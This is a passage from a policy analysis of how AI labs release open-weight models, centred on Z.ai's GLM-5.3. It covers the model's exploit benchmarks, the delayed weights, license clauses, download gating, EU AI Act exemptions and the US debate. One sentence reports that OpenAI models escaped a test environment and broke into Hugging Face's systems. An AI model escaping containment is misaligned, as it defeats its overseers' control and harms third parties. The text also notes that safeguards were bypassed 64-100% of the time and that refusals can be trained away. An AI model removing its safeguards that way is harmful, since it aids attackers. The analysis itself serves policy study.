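| ExploitBench | Develop exploits for real flaws | 24.4% | 32.2% | 54.4% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym (six-hour limit) | Build exploits, 869 tasks | 39 | 70 | 130 | 293 |

The models have similar scores on CyberGym but differ widely on the two exploit tests, where GLM-5.3 more than doubled its predecessor's scores but stayed well behind OpenAI's model. noze points out that Z.ai lists only GLM-5.3, K3 and Qwen3.8-Max as models it ran on ExploitGym itself, so the OpenAI figure comes from elsewhere and the comparison is less direct.

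Other results suggest that Z.ai had more reason for caution than Moonshot. In July, US and UK government institutes tested Moonshot's K3 on the 41 ExploitBench tasks. K3 never achieved the most severe outcome, running the attacker's code on the target, while the most capable closed models did so on an average of 20 tasks with their safeguards off. *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?* (Blanco, 2026) describes a comparison in which Z.ai's GLM-5.3 built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too risky for a general release.

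### Holding the weights back

Z.ai planned to use its two-week delay in releasing open weights to run tests, strengthen safeguards and give selected security partners a head start, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) quotes Gabriel Wagner of the research group Concordia AI, who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly citing safety as its reason for such a delay.

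The safety work added only about eight to eleven days to the gap that Z.ai already left between launch and release. According to Hugging Face's record of the model, Z.ai created the repository on August 25, eleven days after the announcement, and noze reports that the weights appeared that day. Z.ai may have uploaded the files before making them public, which would add up to three days. GLM-5.2's weights came out three days after its launch, according to Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*.

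The delay probably cost Z.ai little as well. Coding plan subscribers and API customers could use GLM-5.3 from the first day, so the lab was earning money from the model while nobody else could host it. The same delay would cost more for a lab that earns nothing until the weights are out, or that expects a rival to release a better model next week.

A head start helps defenders only if they can use it to fix flaws. As an invented example, suppose a new model can find 1,000 flaws in widely used software, and partners with early access find and fix a tenth of the remaining flaws each week. They would fix 190 in two weeks and about 815 in sixteen. When Z.ai announced its model, it already had a list of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, and it offered to scan other projects for their maintainers. But maintainers still have to write patches and users have to install them, which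 often takes longer than two weeks.

Anthropic gave defenders more time by limiting Mythos Preview to trusted partners in the spring. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that those partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Anthropic could restrict access because it wasn't planning to publish the weights. The partners' head start ended when another lab published a similar model.

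Z.ai's two-week delay was also short for outside testing. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on July 8, 22 days after the weights came out. It published its findings on GLM-5.3 on September 17, more than three weeks after that model's repository appeared. If a government evaluator needs about three weeks, Z.ai would have had to wait longer for the results to influence the release.

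Z.ai also announced an end date for the delay before it had finished the tests. That reassured developers waiting for the weights, but it suggests that the lab expected to release them almost regardless of the results. A stricter condition would specify a result that postpones the release, such as a safeguard failing more than a set share of simulated attacks.

### A duty to keep the safeguards

Developers train models to refuse some requests, and Z.ai said it had added safeguards to GLM-5.3 that reject malicious requests but still allow defensive testing. Fasano and colleagues, who work for Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time in simulated tests, depending on the technique. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

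Stronger training would not have solved the problem. CAISI notes in its full assessment of GLM-5.2 that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however well they resist clever prompts. They can train the refusals away or delete the parts of the model that produce them. Some of Z.ai's work during the delay was therefore effective only when people used the model unmodified.

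A developer that can't technically prevent users from removing a model's safeguards can still forbid it in the license. The Open Model License that NVIDIA was using in 2025 automatically ended a user's rights if they disabled a safety guardrail without replacing it with a substantially similar one. Once the developer has built the guardrail and written the clause, it spends almost nothing more on the condition. The user has to keep the guardrail or build a replacement, which could be expensive for a company whose product keeps triggering refusals, such as a tool that analyzes malware.

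The clause is weakest against attackers, who can remove the guardrail in private and have little reason to fear losing a license. It is more likely to work against a company that openly sells access to a model and advertises it as "uncensored", because the developer can see the advertisement. Security researchers fall awkwardly between the two, because their job is to find out whether the guardrail can be removed. The ban on bypassing safety measures in Llama 3.2's policy has the same problem.

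NVIDIA is moving away from the duty for at least some of its own models. It plans to use OpenMDW, which has no such clause, for four model families. NVIDIA still applies its own terms to other labs' work. NVIDIA's *GLM-5.3-Flash*, a catalog page for Z.ai's smaller model, puts downloads under the NVIDIA Open Model Agreement and lists MIT as additional information. The weights are also available under MIT alone on Z.ai's Hugging Face page, so users can avoid any safeguard that NVIDIA requires and Z.ai doesn't.

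Z.ai doesn't require one for the larger GLM-5.3 either. The only condition its license adds to the MIT license is the security review for large hosts, and according to noze, it also explicitly grants a right to fine-tune the model. Z.ai built refusals into the model but allows anyone to remove them. When it announced the model, Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used it.

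Safeguards can inconvenience ordinary users even when they don't stop attackers. On Hugging Face, one user of GLM-5.3 posted a complaint titled "Safety Maxxed to oblivion" and wrote that GLM-5.2 hadn't had the problem. Most of the post is about the model making things up and calling itself Claude, so it is weak evidence that the refusals were too broad. But a user bothered by refusals can lawfully switch to a version without them.

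### Gated downloads

A developer that gates a model on Hugging Face can approve access requests automatically or by hand. Users may have to answer the developer's questions and wait for a decision. The developer also gets a record of who accepted the terms.

Z.ai screened applicants for its security partnership with an online form. *GLM-5.3 Cybersecurity Partnership Program*, a demonstration page on Hugging Face, reproduces that form using the site's gating feature and states that each request will be reviewed manually. Z.ai could have used the same feature for the weights, but Hugging Face lists GLM-5.3 as not gated, so anyone could download it without giving a name once the delay ended.

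One reason may be the work of checking applications. noze counted 94,403 downloads of GLM-5.3 by September 2, roughly a week after the repository appeared. Many were repeat downloads by the same people or automated systems. If one in twenty represented a separate applicant and each application took ten minutes to check, Z.ai would have needed about 790 hours of staff time, or nearly 20 working weeks for one person. Automatic approval avoids this work but lets in anyone who fills in a form, even under a false name.

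The larger weakness is that a gate on the developer's page doesn't cover copies published elsewhere. Unsloth, a company that adapts models to run on smaller machines, had published compressed versions of GLM-5.3 that people had downloaded 74,544 times by the same date. A gate on Z.ai's page would have identified only Unsloth and would not have affected those downloads unless Unsloth had added a gate too. For a gate to cover copies, the license has to require anyone who republishes the model to gate it as well, and each new copy is another chance for someone to ignore that requirement.

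It is hard to tell how many users a gate drives away. Hugging Face records which models are gated, but comparing their downloads with those of ungated models would mostly show differences between the labs that use gates and those that don't. Meta, for example, gated its Llama models on the site, and they were still among the most popular open-weight models. A small lab whose model has a dozen close substitutes would presumably lose more users. The fairest comparison would use models whose developers added or removed a gate without changing the weights. It would also count downloads of third-party copies, because some users would switch to those.

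Chae and colleagues argue for making downloads somewhat less convenient, including by requiring users to acknowledge the model's safety information. They also want hosting platforms to delist models repeatedly linked to misuse. Unlike gating, delisting also lets the platform remove copies that other people have uploaded to the same site.

### Z.ai's security review

Hugging Face lists the released GLM-5.3's license as "other", with the name "glm-5.3", although SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai debuts GLM-5.3 with long-horizon coding, cybersecurity upgrades* (2026) reported on the day of the announcement that the weights would come out under an open-source license. That was a reasonable guess because GLM-5.2 had used MIT. Z.ai released the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash under MIT at about the same time, which may be why some accounts give MIT as the license for both models. The security review applies only to the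 larger model.

The clause, which Brand and Lambert quote in full, requires hosting businesses with more than $10 billion in group revenue to pass the review before any commercial use of GLM-5.3 or anything derived from it. Z.ai decides the review's scope and method, though the license requires it to do so "reasonably".

Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Alibaba are far above the threshold. Cloudflare, which the consultancy IntuitionLabs names as a host of GLM-5.3, earns much less than $10 billion a year, so it doesn't need a review. According to noze, the clause also leaves out companies that only relay requests to models hosted by others. A large cloud company might therefore be able to offer GLM-5.3 by passing customers' requests to a smaller host, although hosting other models itself could still bring it under the clause.

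The review requires staff time from Z.ai and some expertise in judging other companies' security. The burden on a cloud company is harder to predict because the license doesn't describe what the review involves. A US company might have to show a Chinese lab how it screens customers and protects its systems, and some of its customers would object to that. Unlike a ban on misuse, this condition remains fairly effective when the weights are copied, because a cloud company that got them from a relabeled copy would still have to sell the model under its own name.

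#### As protection against misuse

GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, and few people own a machine that can run it. Most users will rent access from a host, so a condition on hosts reaches many people who will never download the weights. A large cloud company could offer the model to millions of customers within days. Before it does, Z.ai can ask how the company verifies its customers' identities and whether it would notice someone using the model to attack a hospital. Unlike K3's license, the clause doesn't require a commercial agreement. Z.ai introduced the clause with the same model whose exploit skills had led to the delay.

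The revenue threshold doesn't fit this reading well, because revenue is a poor measure of how carefully a company screens its customers. The largest cloud companies already have security teams, identity checks and reputations to protect. A two-person hosting company that accepts anonymous payments is much more attractive to a criminal, yet it needs no review. A clause written only to prevent misuse would more likely cover every host and exempt those that meet a published standard. It would probably also require hosts to keep the safeguards on, which Z.ai's license doesn't.

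#### As bargaining power

A cloud company must satisfy Z.ai's review before it can sell GLM-5.3. This requirement could give Z.ai commercial leverage, since it can take its time and suggest a partnership during the review. The clause borrows K3's wording, which Moonshot wrote to get hosts to negotiate. Z.ai also competes with those hosts through its own API, and it would benefit from the revenue. A Bloomberg Intelligence analyst quoted by eWeek called Z.ai's commercial position "completely unsustainable".

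Z.ai has required commercial users to register before, according to a copy of the license for GLM-4, an earlier model. The license allowed free academic use. Commercial users had to register through a form but could then use the model for free, so the form seems to have given the lab a list of its business users more than any income.

The threshold also gives some reason to doubt that Z.ai mainly wanted to be paid for hosting. Z.ai could have covered far more companies by copying Moonshot's $20 million limit. It could also have put the clause on Flash, which had 441,348 downloads by September 2, nearly five times as many as the larger model. And because Z.ai must set up the review "reasonably", a refused company would have some grounds to object if the real reason was price.

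The clause could serve both safety and bargaining power, and its text fits both purposes about equally well. Z.ai's conduct would be better evidence of its motive. If it published the criteria, reviewed companies quickly and asked for nothing else, safety would seem to be the motive. If reviews tended to end in revenue-sharing deals, or competitors such as Alibaba waited much longer than others, bargaining power would be more likely.

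### A usage policy beside a permissive license

The easiest safety condition to adopt is a usage policy posted on a web page. The developer releases the model under an Apache or MIT license and doesn't connect the license to the policy. Chae and colleagues measured how common this is in their audit of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of January 11, 2026.

| Where the usage policy is | Share of the 500 models |
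|---|---|
| Inside a custom license (Llama, RAILs, DeepSeek's agreement) | 17.8% |
| Separate, but the model's page mentions it (Gemma) | 3.4% |
| Separate, and the model's page doesn't mention it (Qwen) | 19.2% |
| None counted | 59.6% |

Chae and colleagues report that 21.2 percent of the models have a usage policy, which is the sum of the first two rows. Counting Qwen's policy would raise the figure to 40.4 percent. They leave it out because nothing that comes with a Qwen model refers to it, which seems right from a user's point of view. The Gemma row covers models that were popular in January, before Google moved Gemma 4 to Apache, so its share should shrink as people switch to Gemma 4.

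Whether users see safety terms depends mainly on who made the model. Meta and Google consistently published licensing information along with safety and usage terms, while other developers published very little, even for heavily downloaded models. Popularity explained less than 1 percent of the variation in how much each page covered safety and related topics. This suggests that users aren't pressing developers for this information, or that developers aren't responding to them.

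Three quarters of the 500 pages had some safety-related content, but the audit found it by searching for keywords, which can appear on a page that makes no safety commitment. For example, GLM-5.3's page, published after the audit, gives scores from three hacking tests and presents the model's cyber skills as a selling point, so a search for security terms would find many matches. But the page has no section on safeguards or misuse.

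A separate policy has no obvious way to take effect under Apache 2.0. Chae and colleagues point to the broad rights the license grants, to section 4, which lists all the conditions for passing the work on, and to section 9, which doesn't require anyone to accept the license.

Releasing a model under a familiar license, with a separate usage policy, suits a developer that wants users and also wants to be on record against misuse. The policy takes a little legal work to write, and it deters almost nobody from using the model because hardly anyone reads it and companies can rely on the license they know. For the same reasons, it has little effect on how people use the model. Copies of the model also lack the policy, because it was never among the model's files.

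### Registration when the developer runs the model

OpenAI and Anthropic also publish usage policies, but they require organizations to register before using their models with the strongest exploit skills. Applicants state who they are and what they want to do, and the company decides whether to give them access. Every request still passes through the company's servers, so the company can keep logs, refuse particular requests, close accounts used to attack third parties, and improve its safeguards for all customers at once. Users never receive the weights, so they can't copy them.

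Z.ai set up a similar program for its hosted service, giving only vetted security partners access to the more sensitive exploit features. This worked in the same way as the American programs while the weights were private, but once Z.ai published them, anyone with enough hardware could run the same model and remove its refusals. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes Z.ai's guardrails as temporary and the registration at OpenAI and Anthropic as permanent.

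Registration burdens honest users in ways that open weights don't. They have to reveal their plans, wait for a decision and risk having the company's filters block defensive work as an attack. Earlier in the summer, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Axios, the guardrails on leading US models blocked Hugging Face's investigation, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 instead. A company under attack can't wait for approval, and running an open model on its own servers also lets it keep the evidence private.

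It is still unclear how much harm the open release has done. According to Blanco, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, says nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by October 6, which he thinks weakens the case for banning such models. But six weeks is a short time, and investigators can rarely tell which model an attacker used. OpenAI could search its logs for an attack made through a registered account, but Z.ai has no logs from copies of GLM-5.3 that other people run.

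## How law affects the choice of terms

Law can impose fewer requirements on developers who choose certain release terms. The EU, for example, excuses developers from some paperwork if they publish a model under an open-source license. Law can also make it risky to release a model in a particular country, and some developers respond by excluding that country from the license.

### What the EU exemption is worth

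The EU's AI Act imposes duties on anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the European market. Uploading weights to a public site where Europeans can download them counts as doing so, wherever the developer is based. The Act exempts open-source models from some of these duties. The European Commission (2025) explains how it interprets the exemption in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, published that July.

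| Duty | Qualifying open-source license | Any other license |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | No | Yes |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes |

The last two duties remain because an open license reveals little about what data the developer used or whether it respected copyright.

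The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Kimi K3 is probably large enough to exceed that threshold, in which case Moonshot would have the full set of duties even under an Apache license. People who fine-tune a model usually have nothing to gain from the exemption either, because the guidelines generally treat them as providers only if they use more than a third of the computing power that went into the original model.

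The benefit therefore goes to the fairly narrow group of developers who train their own models but stay below the threshold. Those who already publish a detailed technical report save little work.

Fines can exceed the cost of the required paperwork. Under the guidelines, starting August 2, 2026, the European Commission can fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is €15 million for any company with turnover below €500 million, which includes most small labs. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

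### What a qualifying license may contain

A qualifying license must let people access, use, modify and redistribute the model. The guidelines give four examples of clauses that disqualify a license: a limit to non-commercial or research use, a ban on redistribution, a restriction that starts above a certain number of users, and a requirement to get a separate commercial license for specific uses.

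The guidelines are less clear about safety conditions. One paragraph allows no restrictions on use except those that ensure attribution and distribution on the same or comparable terms. But a later paragraph lets developers add "specific, safety-oriented terms" against uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. These terms must be proportionate to the risk and based on objective criteria that don't unfairly target particular groups. The two paragraphs are consistent only if the second is an exception to the first. The Open Source Initiative's definition has no such exception, so a license with such terms could count as open source under the AI Act but not under the OSI's definition.

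The guidelines also allow a developer to verify users' identities before a download, as long as the checks don't unfairly discriminate, for example by country of origin. But they treat collecting personal data as a form of payment, which ends the exemption unless the data is used only for the model's security. A developer could keep the exemption while screening applicants for a download, but would lose it by sending their email addresses to a sales team. Optional paid services don't end the exemption, so a developer can publish weights under the MIT license and charge for its own API, as DeepSeek does.

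### Three licenses tested against the guidelines

Apache 2.0 easily meets the license requirement for the EU AI Act's open-source exemptions. The developer also has to publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, and the model has to stay below the systemic-risk threshold.

A responsible AI license (RAIL) might meet the Commission's criteria, depending on its clauses, but a research-only RAIL does not. BLOOM's ban on predicting whether someone will commit a crime looks like what the Commission had in mind, since it names one use and protects a fundamental right. BLOOM's ban on disparaging others is harder to connect to a significant risk. Some company licenses have much vaguer clauses. Tencent (2025) forbids using its Hunyuan image model in a way that "disrespects the social ethics and moral standards" of other countries, which is hardly an objective criterion.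 The duty to pass the restrictions on is probably acceptable, because the guidelines allow developers to require comparable terms.

The guidelines don't explain what happens when a license mixes acceptable and unacceptable restrictions. A strict reading would disqualify the whole license, because the right to use the model would be incomplete. A developer who wants to be certain of the exemption would then do best to drop all use restrictions, even though the Commission allows some.

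A revenue-gated license almost certainly doesn't qualify for the EU AI Act's open-source exemption. The Commission's guidelines don't mention revenue thresholds, but K3's license requires large hosting businesses to get a separate agreement for commercial use, which closely resembles two of the guidelines' disqualifying examples. The Commission also treats a license as monetisation if it is free for some users but requires payment above a certain scale. Z.ai's security review for GLM-5.3 is a closer case because it requires no payment, but a threshold of $10 billion in revenue is hard to defend as a measure of risk.

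The exemption probably hasn't influenced these choices much. Labs that use revenue gates put them mostly on their largest models, some of which may be above the systemic-risk threshold and so wouldn't qualify for the exemption anyway. Google moved Gemma 4 to Apache after the guidelines came out, but its announcement emphasized the benefits to developers.

### Licenses that leave out whole countries

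MiniMax's video model H3 can be downloaded from Hugging Face, but its license excludes the EU, the UK, South Korea and the US. In *People in the United States of America can't use this model*, a thread on the model's page, Shinku wondered how that could work when Hugging Face is in the US.

MiniMax's *Q&A About License* says the company excluded the US because Hollywood studios are suing it over AI-generated video, and the other three places because regulation of such content is changing. MiniMax still sells access to H3 through its API everywhere, because it can filter requests on its own servers but can't control what people do with downloaded weights. The company describes the exclusion as "not yet" and invites organizations in the excluded places to apply for a license.

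A developer might withhold a model's weights in the US but still offer its API there. Suppose, with invented numbers, that releasing the weights in the US is worth $1 million to the developer and carries a 4 percent chance of a $50 million judgment. The expected loss is $2 million, so the developer excludes the US from the release. If the API earns $5 million there and filters reduce the chance of the same judgment to 2 percent, the expected loss is $1 million, so the developer still offers the API in the US.

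It is unclear how much protection the exclusion gives MiniMax. If the studios object to how the company trained its models, limiting who may use the weights doesn't address that objection. One commenter on the Q&A pointed out that nothing stops people in the excluded countries from downloading H3 and that only companies will comply. A hobbyist who tried to apply found that the form required a company name. Another user received a reply, apparently from MiniMax's head of developer relations, that applicants get access automatically. If so, the form does little to check applicants' safeguards, though it gives MiniMax a record of who has promised to have them.

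MiniMax wasn't the first company to do this.

| Model | Places excluded | Reason the company gives |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 to Llama 4, multimodal models | EU | None in the license or FAQ |
| Tencent's HunyuanImage 3.0 | EU, UK, South Korea | None in the license |
| MiniMax H3 | EU, UK, South Korea, US | Lawsuits in the US, unsettled regulation elsewhere |

Meta's exclusion is the narrowest. Its *Troubleshooting & FAQ* explains that the exclusion covers individuals who live in the EU and companies based there. A US company can still have its European staff work with the models, and can sell products containing them to European customers. When Llama 3.2 came out, Durner noted in *Multi-modal Llama EU availability* that Meta also had Hugging Face block downloads from the EU.

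Tencent's exclusion also covers the model's output, so a person in Germany may not display an image that someone else made with it. An earlier Tencent video model had a similar exclusion. In *Hunyuan License?*, Arunderan asked other users whether someone in the EU could post that model's videos on YouTube. Tencent's list of excluded places matches MiniMax's apart from the US, which suggests that regulation may have worried Tencent too.

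The Commission's guidelines give developers an extra reason to exclude the EU completely. If a company elsewhere builds a model into a product and sells it in the EU, the model's developer normally has the duties of a provider. Those duties pass to the company selling the product only if the developer has excluded the EU market "in a clear and unequivocal way", including products meant for that market. Tencent's wording seems to meet this condition. Meta's doesn't, because it allows outside companies to sell such products in the EU, so avoiding these duties is unlikely to be the main purpose of Meta's exclusion. Both companies were using exclusions before the guidelines appeared.

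### The 2026 debate in the United States

The US debate was about whether the government should restrict open-weight models, especially Chinese ones. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that in 2025 the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese labs to its Entity List, which would have required US companies to get a government license to use those labs' models. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that an interagency panel approved listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms in June 2026, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

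The release of K3 in July revived the idea. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against foreign labs that "steal" from American ones through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. A White House official accused Moonshot of doing this with Anthropic's models.

On July 24, 25 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, published a letter defending open weights. *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* (Constantin, 2026) describes how OpenAI and Google joined within days. The number of signers reached 77. The signers argue that open weights increase competition among labs, clouds, chipmakers and applications, and that customers who control their own models don't get locked in to one supplier. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, adds that if Americans can't build on open models,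 the rest of the world will build on Chinese ones. Some signers also had a commercial interest. Nvidia, for example, sells chips to those who run these models.

Anthropic didn't sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on July 27 that the company had never advocated a ban, and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". Anthropic asked for controls on powerful chips, action against industrial-scale distillation, and safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Amodei was particularly worried about biology, where a model might help someone make a virus quickly while a defense takes years.

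Masnick considers this close to a ban in practice, because it would restrict much of what makes open models competitive, and notes that Anthropic has never released an open-weight model. Amodei's proposal treats open and closed models alike in principle, but its effect on each would depend on what the testing involved. If a lab only had to run tests and publish the results, most releases could go ahead. If it had to show that a model was safe even after users removed its safeguards, the most capable open models might never pass, while a closed model with the same abilities could rely on its developer's monitoring.

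### What the government decided

On August 4, the White House showed AI companies a framework for testing advanced models before release. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reports that the White House is asking developers of closed American models with state-of-the-art cyber abilities to submit them voluntarily, and that the framework excludes American open-weight models. The government could still review open models later if their abilities increase sharply. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that the White House had no plans to publish the framework.

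The US exemption differs from the EU's in two ways. It depends on whether the weights are public, not on the license, so, as reported, a lab could add a revenue threshold to its license and remain exempt. It also covers the most capable open models, at least at first, which the EU's exemption excludes.

*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, by mid-October, the United States had no general ban on these models and had taken no Entity List action against their developers. Congress was considering narrower measures. The China FIREWALL Act would stop federal agencies from buying Chinese models or software built on them. A section of the Senate's defense bill would require the Defense Department to ban models from ten Chinese companies, including Moonshot, MiniMax and Alibaba, along with models fine-tuned or distilled from them. Neither had become law.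 A defense supplier covered by such a rule would have to know which model its own was derived from, even if someone had since relabeled it.

The administration first ordered federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI, and China's commerce ministry protested on October 21, according to Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). In November, the Commerce Department tightened its rules on selling AI chips to foreign data centers, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

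Export controls are easier to apply to chips than to published weights. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that the controls work only at certain chokepoints. The government could stop access to a closed model much more easily. On June 12, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to give any foreign person access to its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

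### Whether developers changed their terms

No developer appears to have publicly attributed a change in its release terms to the US debate. MiniMax is the clearest case of a company changing its terms for legal reasons, but it cited lawsuits and regulation, not the threat of sanctions. A few weeks after Bessent's threat, when a Chinese lab had an obvious reason to look careful, Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights. But Z.ai gave safety as its reason, so any link to the US debate is speculation.

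The chip rules could have more influence, though this is also an inference. If the new rules make chips scarcer for Chinese labs, more of them may depend on outside hosts, as Moonshot does for K3. They would then have more reason to publish weights for others to run and to charge the companies that run them.
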